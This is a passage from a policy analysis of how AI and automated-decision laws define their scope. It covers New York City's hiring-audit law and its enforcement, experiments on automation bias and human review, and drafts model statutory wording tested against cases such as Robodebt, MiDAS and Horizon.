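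The consumer organisation Consumer Reports then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and one said that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. These replies suggest that scope matters a great deal, but a firm could say it was exempt either because it had no scoring software or because it gave the score too little weight for the law to cover it. Most of the employers in the sample also hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

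The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 ratios fell below the four-fifths warning level, but auditors interviewed for a related study said many tools on the market fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

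Pooling data can also improve the result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to let an auditor merge results from different jobs and employers. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 25 of 100 Black applicants at one firm, and 50 and 75 at another. The ratio is 0.5 at the first firm, but in the merged data the tool passes half of each group, so the ratio is 1.

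Weak enforcement could also explain the low disclosure. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it ineffective. When auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible ones at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published audits. The comparison therefore measures only how well the department checked employers that disclosed something, not the majority that disclosed nothing.

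The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to look for any. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints.

To show that the law's wording is the reason so few audits appear, a researcher would need to know how many employers use scoring tools and how much weight they give the scores. Enforcement may soon provide a rough test. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. If many more audits appear while the definition stays the same, weak enforcement was probably the main reason there were so few. If investigators keep finding employers that score everyone and lawfully give the score slightly less weight than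 an interview, the definition is the cause. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* already advises employers that they are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

### Experiments on following automated advice

In psychology, automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Experimenters measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, because people who agree with correct advice may have checked it.

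Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with similarly good CVs for 16 occupations. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. People who worked alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. Those who saw biased advice chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't hiring for a real employer, but a recruiter who did the same would satisfy most human-involvement thresholds while mostly passing on the software's bias.

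*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with automated advice, and were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair.

Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of instruction on AI. The doctors could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases. For half of them, the experimenters planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample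 is small, but the doctors were experts who knew that chatbots make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

People may defer to advice in general, not just to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction they believed came from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This weakens the idea that officials are especially deferential to software, but it gives little support to an exemption, because an official who defers to a wrong score does the same damage whatever the reason.

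### When review corrects errors

Defenders of thresholds can point to offices where human review worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline see a risk score for each family and decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault once produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had other evidence to compare with the score, including what the caller had told them.

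A judge can also do better than software. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see an algorithm's risk assessment before setting bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analysed nearly 1,900 of these cases. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and automatically following it would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge made.

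Whether review helps depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on the reviewer. Let e be the share of the software's results that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and f the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

so review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct results leaves 60 + 27 = 87 wrong decisions, a modest improvement. If the software had got only 20 wrong, the same reviewer would leave 12 + 29 = 41, about twice as many as before.

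*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 of a standard deviation, a small effect. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

Simple software that goes badly wrong is therefore a good candidate for human review, but many errors may remain after review. In Michigan, 93% of the MiDAS fraud findings that no person had reviewed were wrong. When the state later re-examined findings in which its staff had played some part, about 44% were wrong. The comparison is rough because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a law that exempted the second group because staff took part would have excluded thousands of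 false accusations.

The evidence best supports an exemption when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, can recognise a wrong result, and can easily overturn it. California's three conditions cover most of this, but not time or workload. A caseworker who must clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, whatever their authority. Effort also matters, as participants in a 2,784-person experiment accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged (Beck et al., *Bias in the Loop*, 2025).

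A reviewer also has to see the cases in which the software did harm. A recruiter who carefully reads the 50 best-scoring applications out of 500 will not see a good candidate among the other 450. Some faults can't be detected from any single case. The bias in the risk profile that DUO used on Dutch students, for instance, could be found only by comparing thousands of them. Testing and audits can make such comparisons, but an exemption based on human involvement usually removes the duty to carry them out.

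## Which wording would close which gap

Several changes of wording could bring Robodebt's averaging or DUO's risk scores under an AI law, but each would also cover some harmless software. Schuett's paper on the scope of AI regulation derives six requirements for a legal definition from existing law, and these can be used to compare the changes. EU law requires proportionality, so a definition must not cover more than the law needs to achieve its aim. It also requires legal certainty, so people must be able to work out their duties. In the United States, a court can strike down a law whose meaning people of ordinary intelligence have to guess. A definition that covers too little makes the law less effective. Practicability and flexibility are good legislative practice, not legal requirements.

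The table gives Schuett's answers, which he describes as necessarily subjective.

| Basis for the scope | Avoids covering too much | Avoids covering too little | Precise | Understandable | Practicable | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing definitions of AI | No | No | No | Debatable | Debatable | Yes |
| Technical approaches | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Applications | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
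| Capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He concludes that lawmakers should define a law's scope without using the term "AI". They should start from the risk they want to reduce, then name the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause it. He borrows an example from the law professors Casey and Lemley, who argued that the law needs rules on unsafe driving more than a ruling on whether a car is a robot.

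Schuett seems to rate technical approaches too generously. He thinks anyone can easily find out how a system works, but at DUO only a few employees knew where the risk profile came from. He also suggests that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would be less risky than one based on supervised learning, but under the definition of supervised learning he quotes, a regression fitted to records of past hires is both simple statistics and supervised learning. Applications score best in his table, and the recorded harms support that, since what officials did with Robodebt's average mattered far more than how the software calculated it.

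*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists two further ways to set a law's scope, which Schuett does not treat separately. A public authority can designate particular systems, or the law can name a kind of output, such as synthetic images. Waller, in *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation*, would regulate the things people do that may harm others, without reference to technology.

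### Six model sentences

The six sentences below are illustrations written for this comparison. No legislature has adopted them.

1. **Human-written rules:** "'AI system' includes software that runs only on rules written by people."
2. **Simple formulas:** "Software is an AI system if a computer estimated any number in its formula from past cases, however simple the formula is."
3. **Effect on a person:** "This law covers software that decides what a person owes, what benefit or qualification they receive, whether they get a job, home, loan or medical treatment, or whether anyone investigates or prosecutes them."
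4. **Assistance:** "Software decides a question if its output assists the person who decides, even if that person can overrule it."
5. **Named tools:** "Nobody may supply software for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and suppliers must register software that can design viruses or toxins."
6. **Presumption:** "If an organisation uses software in decisions about people, the software counts as an AI system unless the organisation proves that it is not one."

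The sentences on human-written rules, simple formulas and the presumption would amend an AI law like the EU's. The sentence on effects would replace the definition of AI, and the sentence on assistance would be added to it. The sentence on named tools could stand alone.

The next table is also an analysis made for this comparison, and no court or regulator has ruled on any of its entries. "Already" means the software meets the EU definition without any change. The bakery's spreadsheet averages past sales to forecast demand for bread, the restaurant's spreadsheet ranks waiters by experience, and the tax calculator is a program a tax office uses to work out bills.

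| Software | Human-written rules | Simple formulas | Effect on a person | Assistance | Named tools | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Until disproved |
| MiDAS | Yes | Only if a learned score flagged cases | Automatic findings only | Yes | No | Until disproved |
| DUO's risk profile | Yes | Only if a computer derived the scores from past cases | No | Yes | No | Until disproved |
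| 2020 grading model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Until disproved |
| Horizon | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Until disproved |
| Virus design tool | Already | Already | No | No | Yes | Already |
| Sexual deepfake app | Already | Already | No | No | Yes | Already |
| Bakery's spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Restaurant's spreadsheet | Yes | No | Only if it rejects people by itself | Yes | No | Until disproved |
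| Thermostat | Yes | Only if it learns | No | No | No | No |
| Tax calculator | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Until disproved |
| Who pays | Almost everyone who makes or uses software | Banks, insurers, hospitals and others that fit formulas to data | Organisations that automate decisions | Every office that consults software about people | Makers of the named tools | Organisations that use the software, including small ones |

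### Rules and simple formulas

A definition that covered human-written rules would bring in all five recorded harms, but also the thermostat and nearly every other program. The legal scholar Barczentewic (2021) objected in *More Than Meets The AI* that even the first draft of the EU Act would regulate a broad array of software at significant cost. The objection is weaker under the EU Act's two stages, because a thermostat maker would have as little to do as the maker of a spam filter. But very many firms would have to do that work to protect people from a much smaller number of programs.

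The exclusion of rule-based software affects public records beyond the US federal inventories. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found that Australian agencies consistently leave rule-based systems out of their published statements on AI use. The tax office, whose records Robodebt used, says it does not consider rules-based analytics to be AI. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports a similar warning from Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana about public algorithm registers that adopt the EU definition.

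The Australian study suggests a compromise: classify software by where its logic came from and how it was validated. Agencies now put rules that experts wrote in the same category as rules that a computer learned from data and then applied mechanically. Separating the two would expose a company that trained a model and retyped its cut-offs as ordinary code. Asking about validation would also have exposed a problem with Robodebt, which assumed that people earn steadily all year, though nobody had shown this. But validation works better as a duty than as part of a definition, because if the law covered only unvalidated software, an agency could escape it by declaring its program sound.

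The sentence on simple formulas also covers the retyped cut-offs, because a computer originally estimated them from past cases. It would also settle the dispute over regression. The data-driven and hand-binned credit scorecards would both be AI, so a bank could not avoid the definition by having an analyst redraw the bands. Most of the cost would fall on banks and insurers, which already validate their models, and on hospitals and small firms, which may not.

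This wording, however, does nothing about the worst recorded harms. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 because a year has 26 fortnights, and Horizon's faults were coding errors. Lawmakers should choose the sentence on simple formulas if they want to end the argument between regulators and banks, but they need something else to prevent another Robodebt.

### Decisions about people

The sentence on effects covers Robodebt and leaves out the bakery and the thermostat, which is a better result than either change to the definition of AI. But it covers only software that makes decisions. Staff chose which students DUO investigated, and Post Office employees chose whom to prosecute, so both organisations could say that people had made the decisions, an excuse that the sentence on assistance would remove.

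A low human-involvement threshold does not help if the same definition covers only certain techniques. New York City's hiring law, for example, is limited to tools "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", in the definition quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings. A points table that a manager made up could fall outside the law even if it determined the outcome of every application.

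Canada's directive on automated decisions comes closest to combining the two sentences. According to the Government of Canada's guide, software can be in scope if it relies on criteria that people developed using their "experience, judgment, discretion and critical thought". This nearly reverses the EU exclusion, because it makes human authorship of the rules a reason to cover the software. DUO's profile would qualify even if staff had invented every score.

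With an exception for calculations, like Canada's, the model wording would no longer cover the tax calculator, but the exception should apply only while the program follows the published formula correctly.

Figures from California give a rough idea of what the sentence on assistance might cost businesses. The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates that its final rules on automated decisions, which exempt technology whose output a qualified person reviews, will cover 5,233 businesses and cost about $448 million over ten years, or about $86,000 per business. For an earlier, broader draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that between 13,082 and 52,326 businesses would be covered. It had no data on how many businesses used such technology, so it assumed 25%, 50% or 100% of those under the state's privacy law.

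At $86,000 per business, the wider draft would have cost between $1.1 billion and $4.5 billion. The true figure would probably be lower, since the extra businesses would tend to use the technology less, and the draft also covered some profiling and training unrelated to the human-involvement threshold. The range is still useful, because the main uncertainty is how many offices consult software about people. An inventory would show that number at much lower cost than imposing the full duties on everyone and counting afterwards.

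### Named tools and the burden of proof

Naming tools has the fewest drawbacks and does not cover the harmless software. It is also the only one of the six changes that adds a rule for the two narrow-tool risks, since both kinds of tool already meet the EU definition. The sentence refers to "software", so, unlike the EU ban on sexual deepfakes, it does not depend on the definition of AI.

Legislators can name only the dangers they already know about. An authority empowered to designate new tools could act faster than a parliament, but it would have the same limit. The wording on viruses and toxins would also cover some useful work, because a laboratory designing vaccine components may use a model that could also design something dangerous. Such a laboratory could tolerate a registration requirement but not a ban.

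The presumption deals with missing information. When California narrowed its threshold, Swati Chintala, a researcher at the campaign group TechEquity, warned that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage", according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). New York City's hiring law has the same problem, because outsiders cannot tell which employers are exempt. If employers had to file their reasons for claiming an exemption, a regulator could spot a violation whenever an employer had neither an audit nor a filing.

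DUO would have struggled to rebut the presumption because so few of its staff could explain the scores, but Robodebt's managers could have rebutted it quickly by showing that officials wrote the formula. A presumption determines who has to produce the evidence, and it doesn't cover software that the definition excludes. It would be more useful alongside the sentence on assistance, because an organisation would then have to show that the output played no part in its decision.

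A school or a restaurant could find it hard to prove that a spreadsheet had no influence, so lawmakers might limit the presumption to suspicious patterns. A statute could, for example, presume that software assisted the decisions if an employer rejected nearly everyone with a low score. Colorado's attorney general already has the power to adopt such presumptions.

### Why a definition cannot supply a duty

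If the EU adopted the sentence on human-written rules, and the Post Office still operated in the EU, Horizon would count as an AI system. The Act's prohibitions would not apply to it, because keeping accounts is not a banned practice. The high-risk rules would not apply either, because Annex III does not mention bookkeeping. The transparency rules mostly concern chatbots and synthetic content. That leaves the duty to support staff's AI literacy. The Act would not require anyone to test Horizon, report its false shortfalls or tell postmasters about known faults, so the new definition would make almost no difference to them.

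Robodebt would be better covered, because Annex III includes the reclaiming of essential benefits, but its operators would still have no high-risk duties until December 2027.

To cover Horizon, lawmakers would have to change both the definition and the list, and add a duty that addresses the fault. A requirement to disclose known errors to anyone accused based on the program's figures would have helped many postmasters.

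Someone also has to enforce the duty. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for 2026–27 to implement its new act on automated decisions, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is too little time to check many of the state's lenders, landlords and employers, and consumers cannot sue under the act. The attorney general can move staff from other work, but under a law this broad, most breaches will probably come to light only through complaints.

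### A wide definition with light duties

A 2021 post on Oxford Law Blogs proposed applying the EU Act to all digital technology, with duties still depending on risk. This would end most disputes about what AI is, because a company could no longer avoid the law by changing its technique. The bakery would have nothing more to do, as long as the lowest risk tier carried no duties.

Four uses of the same simple calculation, an average, show how the duties could rise with the stakes. The tiers are again an illustration.

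| Use of the average | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| A bakery decides how much bread to bake | None |
| A restaurant ranks waiters by their average customer rating | Tell applicants, and give a reason if they ask |
| An agency picks benefit claims to check | List the program publicly, and compare each year whom it selects |
| An agency demands repayment of benefits | Test the program on known cases before use, and confirm each debt from other evidence |

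The strictest duty need not be expensive. Robodebt's managers could have collected payslips from a few hundred people with irregular work and compared their real earnings each fortnight with the average. This would have taken a small team a few weeks and almost certainly exposed the fault. A duty to check results costs less to meet for simple software, because the calculation is easy to run and its errors are easy to trace.

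The boundaries between tiers would also cause disputes, and organisations would have a reason to choose a low tier, as departments do under Canada's directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to review their published impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. Publication lets outsiders challenge a low rating. Regulators could also rely on facts that are hard to dispute, such as the number of people affected, the sum demanded from each, and whether the organisation can reverse the decision.

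The tier should depend on how the software is currently used, not only on the purpose its maker sold it for. Horizon began as a system for keeping branch accounts, which most people would have put in a low tier. When the Post Office first used its figures to accuse a postmaster of theft, Horizon should have moved to the highest tier, and the duties should have applied to the Post Office as well as Fujitsu.
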